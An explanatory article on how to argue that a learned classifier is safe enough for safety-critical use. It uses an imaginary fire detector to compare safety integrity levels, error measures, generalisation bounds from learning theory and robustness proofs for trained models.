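# Assurance evidence for learned classifiers in safety-critical pattern recognition

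## What a safety case asks of a learned classifier

A learned classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes using a rule fitted to examples. A developer collects inputs whose correct classes are known and runs a training procedure on them to produce the rule. The rule reproduces most of those classes and, if the training went well, also classifies new inputs correctly. BSI, the British standards body, contrasts learned systems with human-engineered ones, whose designers write the rules themselves. Manufacturers were using learned classifiers in safety equipment by 2016, when the trade magazine Control Global described neural networks in commercial gas and flame detectors.

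If a classifier's output can trigger or withhold a protective action, somebody has to show that the classifier is good enough before it is used. Any result offered to support that claim is assurance evidence. The usual ways of producing this evidence start from a written specification, which a learned classifier does not have.

Every few seconds, an imaginary industrial fire detector receives 20 numbers, or features, from its sensors: temperatures, smoke densities, gas concentrations and how fast each is rising. It must use these to decide between "fire" and "no fire". The plant's owner will accept at most 1 missed fire in 1,000, and wants that shown with 95% confidence before anyone connects the detector to the sprinklers. *Early warning fire detection system using a Probabilistic Neural Network* describes a real prototype with four sensors and a neural network, built because a detector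 has to become more reliable before it can control fire suppression automatically.

### When the examples are the specification

Suppose first that the detector were ordinary software, with a specification that requires an alarm whenever the air temperature passes 70 °C. A tester could work out from the specification what the program should do at 69 °C and at 71 °C, then check whether it does. This check provides evidence because the expected answers come from the specification, which is independent of the program.

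For the learned detector, the only full statement of what counts as a fire is a collection of labelled recordings. Checking the classifier against the recordings it trained on shows only how well it fitted them. A lookup table that stored every recording would score perfectly but could not classify a new fire. A held-out test set, made up of labelled examples not used to train or choose the model, is a fairer check, but it still covers few of the possible inputs. Dividing each of the 20 features into only ten levels gives 10²⁰ possible readings, more than any laboratory could cover with test fires.

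The recordings can also be a flawed specification. If nobody thought to burn a lithium battery, neither the training data nor the test data contain a battery fire, so the classifier can pass every test despite the gap.

Morgan and Austin (1995), in *Safety critical neural networks*, also identified specification as the obstacle. They wanted a "rigid" specification, meaning one not open to misinterpretation, but found no method for writing one for a neural network. They expected existing verification methods to fail because people use neural networks for problems that resist formal description, and they suggested that more complete testing might have to replace those methods. They thought the simplicity of a network compared with most software made it tempting to believe that proving conformance to a rigid specification would be fairly easy. They also saw no easy way to split a network into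 useful parts and check each separately, as engineers do with a large conventional program.

An engineer can still write down parts of the fire detector's specification, such as "alarm whenever all the temperature sensors read above 200 °C". Nobody can write down the rest, which is why the detector uses a learned classifier.

### Demands, misses and integrity levels

Safety engineers have settled terms for what the plant owner wants. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) defines a hazard as a situation that is potentially dangerous to people, society or the environment. A demand is an occasion on which the safety function is needed, which here means a real fire. A missed detection is a demand that the classifier fails to recognise, and a false alarm is a report of a hazard that is not there. A safety case is a document that sets out a structured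 argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British defence standard that Kurd and Kelly cite calls for a "well-organised and reasoned justification based on objective evidence".

How good is good enough? In much of industry the reference point is IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, separates two kinds of requirement under it. A safety function requirement states what the system has to do, for instance open the sprinkler valve within a minute of ignition. A safety integrity requirement states how probable it must be that the system does so satisfactorily. The standard grades integrity in four safety integrity levels, or SILs. As Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* explains, engineers count failures per hour for a function that operates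 continuously and failures per demand for one that acts only when required. A fire detector watches all the time, but it has to act only when there is a fire, so the relevant figure is the average probability of failure on demand. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a presentation from the 61508 Association, gives the bands:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
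|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | from 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 | more than 10, up to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | from 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 | more than 100, up to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | from 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | from 1 in 100,000 to just under 1 in 10,000 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 times |

One missed fire in 1,000 is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. However, the figures in the table apply to the whole safety function, and sensors, wiring and valves also fail. If the classifier alone misses one fire in 1,000, the complete system will fail more often than that and can reach SIL 2 at best.

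Whether a classifier's mistakes belong in this budget is debatable. The standard's failure probabilities were developed for hardware that breaks at random, whereas engineers normally treat a software fault as a design error to be prevented by careful development. Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that many machine-learning models are statistical models, so part of the budget for dangerous random failures must cover their errors. That seems right for the fire detector, but the randomness comes from which fire breaks out, because a trained classifier that no longer changes always gives the same answer to the same readings. Hardware calculations also take credit for proof tests, the periodic checks in which a technician finds and replaces a dead sensor. A classifier's blind spot is there from the first day, and replacing the circuit board with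 an identical one does not remove it.

The 95% in the owner's requirement is the level of confidence the test evidence must provide, not the share of fires the detector must catch. A detector whose true miss rate exceeds 1 fire in 1,000 should have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. Small tests fall far short of this standard. A detector that misses 1 fire in 100, ten times the limit, still has a better than one-in-three chance of detecting all of 100 independent test fires.

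### Why overall accuracy is the wrong measure

Developers often summarise a classifier by its accuracy, the share of all inputs that it labels correctly. Accuracy is close to useless for the fire detector because fires are rare. Suppose the detector takes a reading every ten seconds, about 3.15 million a year, and the plant has one five-minute fire in that time. A detector that never reported a fire would miss this one but mislabel only 30 readings, so its accuracy for the year would be 99.999%.

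Accuracy remains a poor measure even when the test data are balanced. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 test recordings are fires and the rest are harmless events such as welding fumes or steam. One detector misses 50 fires and raises no false alarms, while another catches every fire and raises 50 false alarms. Both are 99.5% accurate, but the first misses fires at fifty times the owner's limit, and the second meets the requirement on this sample. Accuracy treats the two kinds of error as equally serious, and it changes with the proportion of fires in the data even if the classifier stays the same.

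The detector needs separate limits on missed detections per fire and on false alarms over some period of normal running. A limit on misses is not enough, because a detector that sounds all day never misses a fire. False alarms also reduce safety, because people learn to ignore an alarm that steam sets off, and eventually somebody switches it off. The four-sensor prototype was likewise meant to improve both sensitivity to real fires and immunity to nuisance alarms.

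A five-minute fire produces 30 readings but counts as one demand. The readings are not 30 independent chances to detect it, because a smouldering cable that looks harmless in one reading will probably look harmless in the next, ten seconds later. The requirement also needs a deadline, so that an alarm raised after the roof has caught fire counts as a miss.

### How the classifiers reach a decision

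A support vector machine (SVM) treats each recording as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, so 20 for the fire detector. Training finds the boundary that separates fires from non-fires with the widest margin, or empty strip, between the two groups. Where the groups overlap, training allows some points inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary, at a penalty that the developer sets. The boundary depends only on the recordings at the edge of the strip, inside it or on the wrong side, which are called support vectors. Removing the other recordings would not change the result. Often no flat boundary separates the groups well enough, so the developer uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that in effect moves the points into a richer space where a flat boundary works better. That boundary is curved in the original 20 dimensions. To classify a new reading,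 the SVM compares it with each support vector, adds up the weighted similarities for and against "fire", and classifies the reading by the difference.

A self-organising map (SOM) is a grid of prototypes, each a set of 20 values that represents a roughly typical reading. For each recording, training moves the nearest prototype towards it, along with that prototype's neighbours on the grid, which move less. After many rounds, the prototypes have spread through the regions where data occur, and neighbours on the grid hold similar readings. Training does not use the labels. To turn the map into a classifier, the developer assigns each recording to its nearest prototype and labels each prototype according to its recordings. A new reading takes the label of its nearest prototype, and its distance from that prototype gives some indication of how unfamiliar the reading is.

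A neural network passes the 20 numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the total through a fixed curve. The last layer produces a score for "fire", which the detector compares with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fires but causes more false alarms. Training starts from arbitrary weights and changes them in small steps, each chosen to reduce the error on the recordings. The finished rule is the whole set of weights, and usually no single weight represents anything an engineer could name.

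Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of when learning from examples can be expected to work. Its central question, which applies to all three kinds of classifier, is how well a rule that does well on the training examples will do on new ones. The answer depends on the number of examples and on the flexibility of the family of rules available to the training procedure, since a very flexible family can fit almost any set of recordings, including their chance features. The standard results also assume that new cases come from the same source as the old. That is a large assumption for the fire detector, because its recordings come from a test chamber and it will have to detect fires in the plant.

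### Kept to advisory roles

In 2001 Paulo Lisboa surveyed the industrial use of safety-related neural networks for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for workplace safety. Kurd and Kelly, who cite his report, list medical systems, industrial process control and defence as typical areas of use. They report that the networks had stayed in advisory roles because nobody had yet produced a convincing argument that they were safe. In an advisory role, the network produces a recommendation, and a person or a conventional system makes the decision.

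The obstacle was the lack of a safety argument, which good performance did not supply. Kurd and Kelly discuss ensembles, in which developers train several networks by different methods and combine their outputs. Ensembles did better on test sets, but nobody could determine what function each network performed. Hessami and Sutherland (2019) wrote in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems* that experts still considered it impossible to prove neural-network-based systems acceptably safe in critical applications.

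HSE's later study, *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), collected 247 uses of AI across 14 sectors, 150 from an anonymous survey and the rest from HSE staff. One respondent uses cameras to spot missing protective equipment, and supervisors review what the software flags. Another uses a language model to write safety documents for low-risk tasks only, and managers check them. Both uses are advisory, but the collection also includes autonomous vehicles and robots, so AI is no longer restricted to advisory uses everywhere. The sample is not representative, because the survey went out mainly through LinkedIn and respondents differed considerably in how much they knew about assurance.

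### Kurd and Kelly's criteria

Kurd and Kelly set out what the missing argument would have to establish. They use Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram in which a top claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence. Their top claim, supported by four criteria, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical context. The criteria were written for neural networks, but none of them depends on the type of classifier. Kurd and Kelly later designed a constrained self-organising map with the criteria in mind.

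**Correct mapping.** The network must perform the function its designers wanted. Kurd and Kelly accept a partial match if the developer has identified and dealt with the hazards in the part covered. The fire detector's safety case might cover only open flames, with a conventional smoke alarm handling smouldering fires. The lack of a specification affects this criterion most, because nobody has written out the target function that defines "correct".

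The classifier's behaviour must be **predictable and repeatable**, so learning must not spoil answers that were right before, which is a risk if the network keeps adapting in service. Freezing the classifier before installation, an option Kurd and Kelly mention, makes its behaviour repeatable but prevents it from adapting as the plant changes.

**Tolerance of faulty inputs.** A fault here is an input outside the specified set, such as a reading from a smoke sensor stuck at zero. The network must either detect and suppress the fault or stay in a safe state. Kurd and Kelly treat this criterion as optional, depending on the application. A detector with 20 ageing sensors in a dirty building almost certainly needs to meet it.

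**No hazardous outputs.** The network must not produce a dangerous output for any input. The suggested remedies are monitors and bounds on the output, which suit a network that sets a valve position or a rudder angle. They do little for a classifier with two possible answers. "No fire" is a valid output that is hazardous only when there is a fire, so a monitor would have to recognise the fire itself to catch the error. For the fire detector, this criterion is therefore largely the same as correct mapping.

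The criteria include no numbers, and Kurd and Kelly leave the detailed supporting arguments to later work, but they are more definite about the kinds of argument they want. Following the defence standard, they distinguish between test-based arguments, which rely on the system's observed behaviour, and analytical arguments, which rely on examining its internal workings. They hold that a highly critical application needs both, and that earlier work on neural networks had offered almost only test results. In their view, analysing a network only through its inputs and outputs would not be enough to establish correct mapping. They also give more weight to evidence about the finished product than to evidence that the developers followed a prescribed process.

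A miss rate is an average over the fires the testers chose to light, so there is reason to ask for more evidence. That is a lot to ask, and the plant owner might object that the requirement mentions only a properly measured miss rate below 1 in 1,000. But suppose that 1 test fire in 2,000 was a smouldering cable and the detector misses every one of them. It could meet the limit in the test chamber and still miss most fires in a cable tunnel, where most start that way, and nobody could tell this from the test score alone. An engineer who could see inside the classifier might find the blind spot, though inspection alone would not tell her how often such fires occur.

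## Error bounds from computational learning theory

Computational learning theory gives upper limits, called generalisation bounds, on a classifier's error on new cases. Each bound is the error on the training examples plus an allowance for the freedom the training procedure had in choosing a rule.

The classic bound is the probably approximately correct (PAC) bound, which grew out of a model of learning that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε. For the plant owner, ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.05. The probability refers to the draw of the training examples, so the chance that they are unrepresentative enough for the error to exceed ε is at most δ.

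### Counting the rules

In a very simple fire detector, each of the 20 features has a fixed alarm level. Training only decides which features to connect, and the alarm sounds when any connected feature passes its level. There are 2²⁰ ways to choose the features, so the family H contains about a million rules. If training finds a rule that catches every training fire, how many fires must there have been for this to be good evidence?

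Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, treats each example as the flip of a biased coin. The argument has four steps:

1. Call a rule bad if it misses more than a fraction ε of fires. The chance that a bad rule catches one randomly chosen fire is less than 1 − ε.
2. The chance that it catches m independent fires is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
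3. Training could have picked any rule in the family. The chance that at least one bad rule catches all m fires is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most |H|·e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of rules.
4. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many fires, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule with a perfect record is good enough. For the fire detector, (ln(1,000,000) + ln(1/0.05)) / 0.001 ≈ (13.8 + 3.0) / 0.001, so about 16,800 fires are enough.

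All of those examples must be recordings of fires, because the owner's limit applies to missed fires and recordings of steam or welding fumes give no information about them. If 1 recording in 10 is of a fire, the developer needs 168,000 recordings in total.

Most of the 16,800 fires are needed because the developer is choosing among a million rules. If she had fixed one rule beforehand, ln|H| would be zero and about 3,000 fires would be enough, which is why a held-out test set gives a simpler bound. The number of fires grows slowly with the number of rules, so squaring the number of rules to a trillion adds only 13,800 fires. But the count of rules has to include every rule the developer might have ended up with. If she tries 50 different sets of alarm levels and keeps the best, the family is 50 times larger and she needs another 3,900 fires.

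Langford's version, which he calls the Occam's Razor bound, also covers rules that miss some training fires. One miss raises the requirement from 16,800 fires to about 19,800. His version also lets the developer divide the allowance unevenly by giving each rule a weight before she sees the data. If she has good engineering reasons to expect that one particular rule will be chosen, she can give it half the total weight. If that rule is chosen and misses no training fires, 3,700 fires are enough. Every other rule needs slightly more fires than it did before.

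Langford shows that this bound cannot be tightened much without extra information about the rules or the data, by constructing learning problems in which the true error reaches the limit almost as often as δ permits. He also tested a version of the bound on decision trees, using public data sets. The resulting limit was always below 100%, and on some of the smaller data sets it was lower than the limit obtained by holding back a fifth of the examples for testing.

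### VC dimension

Most learning algorithms choose a classifier from an infinite family. For example, a flat boundary in 20 dimensions has 20 weights and an offset, each of which can take any value, so an error bound based on the number of classifiers no longer works. In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a substitute for that number, the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way.

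For example, a straight line on a sheet of paper can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle. *Learning Interpretable Models* (Rüping, 2006) explains why a line cannot produce every labelling of four points. If the points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. The VC dimension of straight lines on paper is therefore 3. For flat boundaries in general, it is one more than the number of features, so it is 21 for the fire detector's 20 features.

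A finite VC dimension matters because rules that give the same labels to every example in a sample count as one rule for that sample. Vapnik's proof compares the errors on two samples of m examples each, so 20,000 examples if m is 10,000. There are 2^20,000 ways to label those, and the logarithm of that number is about 13,900. Flat boundaries in 20 dimensions can produce so few of them that the logarithm is at most 165. The union of chances in step 3 then works much as before. In a widely used form of Vapnik's bound, with h for the VC dimension, the result is:

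true error ≤ training error + √{[h(ln(2m/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / m}

With h = 21, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.13, so the true error may exceed the training error by up to 13 percentage points. Under this bound, a linear detector that caught all 10,000 training fires could still miss 13% of new ones, which is 130 times the owner's limit. The version that Rüping derives has an extra factor of 8 under the square root, which raises the possible gap to 37 points. Both versions are valid, and they differ because one proof bounds the error more tightly than the other.

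The developer would need about 390 million fires to reduce the allowance to 0.1 of a percentage point. The square root is a large part of the reason, since halving the allowance takes about four times as many examples. The allowance shrinks much faster for rules without training errors. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, cite a classical result that the number of examples needed by any procedure that finds such a rule grows as (h/ε)ln(1/ε) + (1/ε)ln(1/δ). The result omits a constant multiplier, and if that were 1, the fire detector would need about 148,000 fires.

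The bounds are looser for neural networks, because their VC dimension grows with the number of weights. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) describes the older bounds for deep networks as so pessimistic that they amounted to guaranteeing an error below 200%. Researchers call such bounds vacuous.

### Margins

The SVM's wide margin can limit the VC dimension even when there are many features. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) considers flat boundaries whose empty strip is at least ρ wide, on data that fit inside a sphere of radius R. Their VC dimension is essentially at most min{d, 4R²/ρ²} + 1, where d is the number of features. For the 20 raw features, the margin lowers this bound only if the strip is wider than 0.45R, which is unlikely with noisy sensor data. The margin is far more useful after a kernel transformation. The Gaussian kernel in effect moves the readings into a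 space with infinitely many dimensions, where flat boundaries have an infinite VC dimension if the margin is not restricted. Requiring a strip at least 0.2R wide reduces the bound to 101.

It would be wrong simply to put 101 into Vapnik's formula, because the developer learns how wide the strip is only after training, and the formula needs a family fixed in advance. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor solved this problem in 1999 with a bound that holds for all margins at once. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, trace the improvements since then and prove a bound that nobody can improve by more than a constant factor. Let γ be the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, in units where R is 1. If no example lies on the wrong side, their bound reduces to:

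true error ≤ c·[ln(eγ²m)/(γ²m) + ln(e/δ)/m]

The bound does not depend on the number of features. Its first term depends on the margin γ and the number of training examples m only through γ²m, so halving the margin has the same effect on that term as discarding three quarters of the data. When the classes overlap, the full bound lets the developer choose γ afterwards and count every training example with a margin below γ as an error. A larger γ increases the number of these errors but reduces the allowance.

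Larsen and Schalburg prove that the constant c exists but give no value for it, so a safety case cannot quote a figure from the bound. If c were 1, 10,000 examples and a γ of 0.1 would give a limit of about 6%. They accept that their improvement on the previous bound is arguably small. The improvement settles how error depends on the margin and the sample size for SVMs in general, not for a particular detector.

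### Leaving one example out

Another argument for SVMs uses the support vectors. Leave-one-out testing trains an SVM on all the training examples except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each example. *Span error bound for weighted SVM with applications in hyperparameter selection* (2018) explains why most of these tests cannot fail. An example that is not a support vector is on the correct side of the boundary learned from the full training set, and removing it does not move that boundary, so only support vectors can cause leave-one-out errors.

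The SVM has never seen the example it is tested on, so the leave-one-out error is a fair estimate of its error on new cases. More exactly, its average over all the training sets that chance might have supplied equals the average error of SVMs trained on one example fewer. This gives:

average true error ≤ average number of support vectors / m

For missed detections, m is the number of training fires, and the numerator is the number of those fires that are support vectors. An average of 10 support vectors among 10,000 training fires would meet the owner's figure of 1 in 1,000. That is much better than Vapnik's 13 points, and the developer can get the number of support vectors directly from the trained classifier.

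Both sides of the inequality are averages over training sets, but the owner is buying one detector trained on one set. Suppose that 9 in 10 possible training sets produce a detector that misses nothing, while the tenth produces one that misses 1 fire in 100. The average miss rate is 1 in 1,000, which is at the limit. But the owner has a 10% chance of receiving a detector with a miss rate ten times the limit, and he agreed to accept only a 5% chance.

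An error rate cannot be negative, so its average gives a crude guarantee. If the average is a, the chance that the error rate exceeds ε is at most a/ε. For this bound to be 5% with ε = 0.001, the average must be 1 in 20,000, which means that no more than 1 fire in 20,000 could be a support vector. Even then, the developer would know only the share of support vectors in her own training set, not the average share that the theorem requires.

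A better bound uses the fact that the support vectors alone are enough to rebuild the SVM. If an SVM has 21 support vectors among 10,000 examples and makes no training errors, it is one of the rules that training on 21 of those examples could produce. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose them is 148. Putting 148 in place of ln|H|, and the 9,979 other examples in place of m, gives an error of at most 1.5% with 95% confidence. This guarantee for one classifier is about seven times the leave-one-out bound of 0.21%, which applies to the average error when the average number of support vectors is 21.

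Vapnik and Chervonenkis in effect asked in 1974 whether bounding the error of one trained classifier takes more examples than bounding the average error, beyond those needed for the chosen confidence level. Bousquet and colleagues answered in 2020 that, with d features, an SVM needs a number of examples that grows as d/ε + (1/ε)ln(1/δ), and no other learning method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With a constant of 1, the fire detector would need about 23,000 examples. The theorem assumes that a flat boundary perfectly separates fires from non-fires, which is unlikely for a smouldering cable next to a steam leak. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) connects this work with the margin, γ. On data that a flat boundary can separate, the number of essential support vectors, meaning those whose removal would change the boundary, is at most r²/γ², where r is the radius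 of the data, so a wide margin implies few of them.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The bounds so far either count rules or measure how flexible a family is. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, instead measure how far training has moved the developer from her starting point. Before seeing the data, she spreads weight over all possible rules in a distribution P, the "prior". After training she chooses a second distribution Q, the "posterior", concentrated on rules that fit the data well. Langford states the result as follows:

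KL(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln((m + 1)/δ)] / m

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. On the left side of the inequality, it compares two error rates, and the developer solves for the largest true error that satisfies the inequality. On the right side, it is the penalty for learning. If Q puts all its weight on one rule, KL(Q‖P) is the logarithm of 1 over that rule's prior weight, so the result is almost the same as the Occam's Razor bound. If the rules have continuous parameters, every single rule has a prior weight of zero, and the penalty for choosing one would be infinite. A distribution spread over similar rules has a finite penalty, so the bound can be used for SVMs and neural networks.

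Langford derives the bound for an SVM whose boundary passes through the origin. The prior is a spherical Gaussian over weight vectors, so it favours no boundary direction. The posterior is the same Gaussian moved a distance μ in the direction that the SVM found, and the KL divergence between the two is μ²/2. A larger μ makes the posterior agree more closely with the SVM, but the larger divergence loosens the bound. The bound holds for every μ at once, so the developer may choose the μ that gives the lowest bound. If she has 10,000 training fires, all with a normalised margin of 0.2, which would be a clean data set, the best μ is about 16 and the miss rate is at most 1.7%, which is 17 times the owner's limit.

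The 1.7% applies to a detector that draws a new rule from the cloud for every reading. Such a detector would be unsuitable because it could give different answers to identical readings, and so fail Kurd and Kelly's criterion of repeatable behaviour. One remedy is to take a majority vote over the whole cloud. The majority can be wrong only if at least half the cloud is wrong, so its error is at most twice the cloud's average error. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, also uses PAC-Bayes analysis to obtain guarantees for weighted majority votes. In Langford's case the cloud is symmetrical about the SVM's own direction, so the majority vote is the SVM itself, and it misses at most 3.4%.

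In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes error bound for a neural network with many more weights than training examples. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, attributes much of the recent interest in the subject to their success. Their method looks for a distribution of networks around the trained one that is as wide as possible without spoiling the predictions. If small changes to the weights hardly affect the predictions, the distribution can be wide and the bound's penalty for complexity is small. Later researchers trained networks to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound directly. According to *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, non-vacuous bounds now exist for fairly small image classifiers with large training sets and for language models.

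"Non-vacuous" is a weak criterion for a safety function, since a 40% bound on the error rate would meet it. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) set the harder test of whether a network trained on all the data could be given a tighter error bound than a held-out test set would give. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) still described the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than the estimates from splitting the data into training and test sets.

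### Certification-enhanced bounds

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, October 2026) takes a different approach. It starts from stability, the idea that a classifier generalises well if replacing one training example would hardly change it. Earlier stability bounds for neural networks relied on mathematical properties of the training procedure, such as small enough steps and a smooth loss function (the penalty that training tries to reduce). These bounds do not apply when those conditions are not met, and they are usually vacuous even for small networks.

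Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker compute the stability instead. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, repeats the training run with an interval in place of each weight. At every step, the interval contains the value the weight would have reached if any k training examples had been different. They then pass a new example through the network with the final intervals as weights, which gives a highest and a lowest possible loss. The difference between the two is an upper limit on how much changing any k training examples could change that loss.

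This describes one training set, and a generalisation bound has to cover sets that nobody has drawn. To bridge the gap, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker borrow a device from differential privacy, the study of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. They compute the limit for many values of k, discount each by e^(−βk) because training sets that differ in many examples matter less, and take the largest result, B. With probability at least 1 − δ over the observed training set of m examples:

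average gap between true and training loss ≤ B·exp(β√(½m·ln(1/δ)) + mβ²/8)

With their standard choice of β = 1/√m and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 whatever the size of the training set.

The method still assumes independent examples from one source. It requires only that the loss have a finite range, which the interval calculation checks, and assumes nothing about the smoothness of the loss or the size of the training steps. The tests used small networks. One network separated two interlocking crescents of artificial points. Another distinguished odd from even handwritten digits, using 500 training examples, 50 input features and one hidden layer of 16 units. For photographs and for hate speech on Twitter, a large pre-trained model supplied fixed features, and the method certified only a small classifier on top, again trained on 500 examples. Computing the bound for 100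 values of k took 2 to 3.5 seconds.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier bounds that had valid proofs. Some rival methods estimate the stability numerically instead of proving a limit, and on the crescents, one of these methods repeatedly produced a "bound" below the true gap. The new bounds get looser as networks get deeper or train for longer, because the intervals widen at each step.

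A network for the fire detector, with 20 features, would be about the size of those in the tests, so a developer could try the method. But it would not give the owner what he asked for, because it limits an average over training sets, as the leave-one-out bound does. An appendix gives a bound for the one network actually trained, described there as considerably looser. With 500 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound multiplies the certified change in loss that could result from replacing all 500 examples by about 56. It then adds 5.5% of the range of the loss, which alone is far too much for a limit of 0.1%.

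The experiments also needed held-back data because the calculation averages the width of the loss interval over fresh examples. The digit test used 1,000 of these, twice as many as it used for training. A developer with 1,000 spare labelled fires could instead count how many the detector misses. The calculation also relies on two probability statements, each of which may fail 5% of the time, so the combined confidence is 90%.

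### Where the assumptions fail

Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his framework, and every result above depends on it. In his example of weather forecasting, days are roughly independent if they are well separated, but not if they are neighbours. The fire detector has the same problem. At 30 readings per fire, 16,800 readings might come from only 560 fires. If the readings within each fire are nearly identical, the real sample size is closer to 560, and the bound for a million rules rises from 0.1% to 3%. Even separate fires may not be independent if a technician lit them on the same afternoon with the same batch of fuel. In the extreme case, according to Rüping, a long time series may amount to a single observation. Developers can reduce the problem by treating each fire as one example, but this leaves them with far fewer examples.

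None of the theorems discussed here accounts for differences between the test chamber and the plant. If 5% of the plant's fires are of a type that nobody burned in the chamber, and the detector misses them all, its miss rate is at least 5%. A bound of 0.1% would still be correct for chamber fires. Sensors also age and plant processes change, so a bound that applied at installation can stop applying even if the classifier stays the same.

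Finally, every bound here limits the average error, so a classifier can meet the bound and still fail on one type of fire, such as smouldering cables. The developer could instead establish a separate bound for each type. With ten types and a million rules, she needs about 19,100 fires of each type, or 191,000 altogether, for all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence. She also has to name the types in advance, so the method cannot reveal a dangerous type that she did not think of.

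Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker's results on the crescents show the same tension. They compare their average-case bounds with a uniform bound, which must hold for every possible input, and find that the input with the worst stability usually lies far from any real data. They consider this a weakness of uniform bounds, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict typical performance. But a safety engineer may be worried about precisely those strange readings far from the training data.

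### Choosing between classifiers

The best argument for these bounds is that they help developers choose a classifier, even when they are too weak to certify one. In Vapnik's structural risk minimisation, as Rüping describes it, the developer arranges the possible rules in nested families of increasing VC dimension, picks the family with the lowest bound, and then picks the best rule within it. This discourages the use of a flexible family merely because it fits the training data better. SVM training makes the same trade-off by balancing a wide margin against errors. The 2018 span bound helps developers choose settings that SVM training leaves open, such as the penalty for errors, and neural networks can be trained to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound directly.

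These bounds use only the training data, which is attractive when collecting each example requires lighting a fire. Langford points out that holding examples back can make the learned classifier much worse. In some learning problems, training on the held-back examples as well would have produced a perfect rule instead of one no better than guessing.

A loose bound can rank classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose a linear detector misses 4% of 10,000 training fires, while one from a more flexible family, with a VC dimension of 101, misses 1%. Vapnik's formula adds 13 points to the first and 25 to the second, giving bounds of 17% and 26%, so the linear detector ranks first. The flexible one may well be better, since the true gaps between training and actual miss rates are probably much smaller than the amounts added. Langford observes that training-set bounds are often too loose for analytical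 use, and that only a small fraction of the work on them has proved useful on real problems. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker caution that, in their own method, a change that lowers the bound may only have narrowed the intervals without improving the classifier.

The European aviation regulator asks developers for generalisation bounds, so these bounds do appear in safety cases. For the fire detector, they require the least data if developers first narrow the candidates down to one, which then has to detect only about 3,000 fresh fires without a miss.

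## Mathematical proofs about a trained classifier

Once training is over, a classifier is a fixed formula, and a developer can prove facts about it without the assumptions about new data that every generalisation bound needs. But the proofs cover only how the formula treats a stated set of inputs, not how often those inputs occur. (A network that keeps learning in service has no fixed formula, so engineers try instead to prove that its learning stays stable.)

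The basic property is local robustness at a reading, which means that no change to the input within a stated size alters the classifier's decision. In *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, Ranzato and Zanella (2019) write C for the classifier and P(x) for the set of allowed variations on a reading x, and call the classifier robust at x if C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ in P(x). Usually P(x) allows all features to change at once, each by at most δ in either direction. With two features, P(x) is a square around the reading, and with 20 it is a 20-dimensional box.

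Much of this research is about attackers who alter an image slightly to fool a classifier. Nobody is likely to attack a fire detector that way, but small sensor errors can also alter its input. If each sensor is accurate to within 2%, the same fire can produce slightly different readings on different days, and the detector should recognize it every time.

### A proof by hand

Suppose a linear SVM uses only temperature t and smoke density s, each on a scale from 0 to 10. It computes the score 0.6t + 0.8s − 5 and reports a fire if the score is positive. A reading of t = 5 and s = 5 scores 2, so the SVM reports a fire.

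The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so the reading's score of 2 is also its distance from the boundary, and no change shorter than 2 can cross it. If each sensor can be wrong by up to δ, the worst case is that both read low by δ, which reduces the score by 0.6δ + 0.8δ = 1.4δ. With δ = 1, the lowest possible score is 0.6, so the detector reports a fire for all of the infinitely many readings in the square. With δ = 1.5, the reading t = 3.5, s = 3.5 scores −0.1 and the detector misses the fire.

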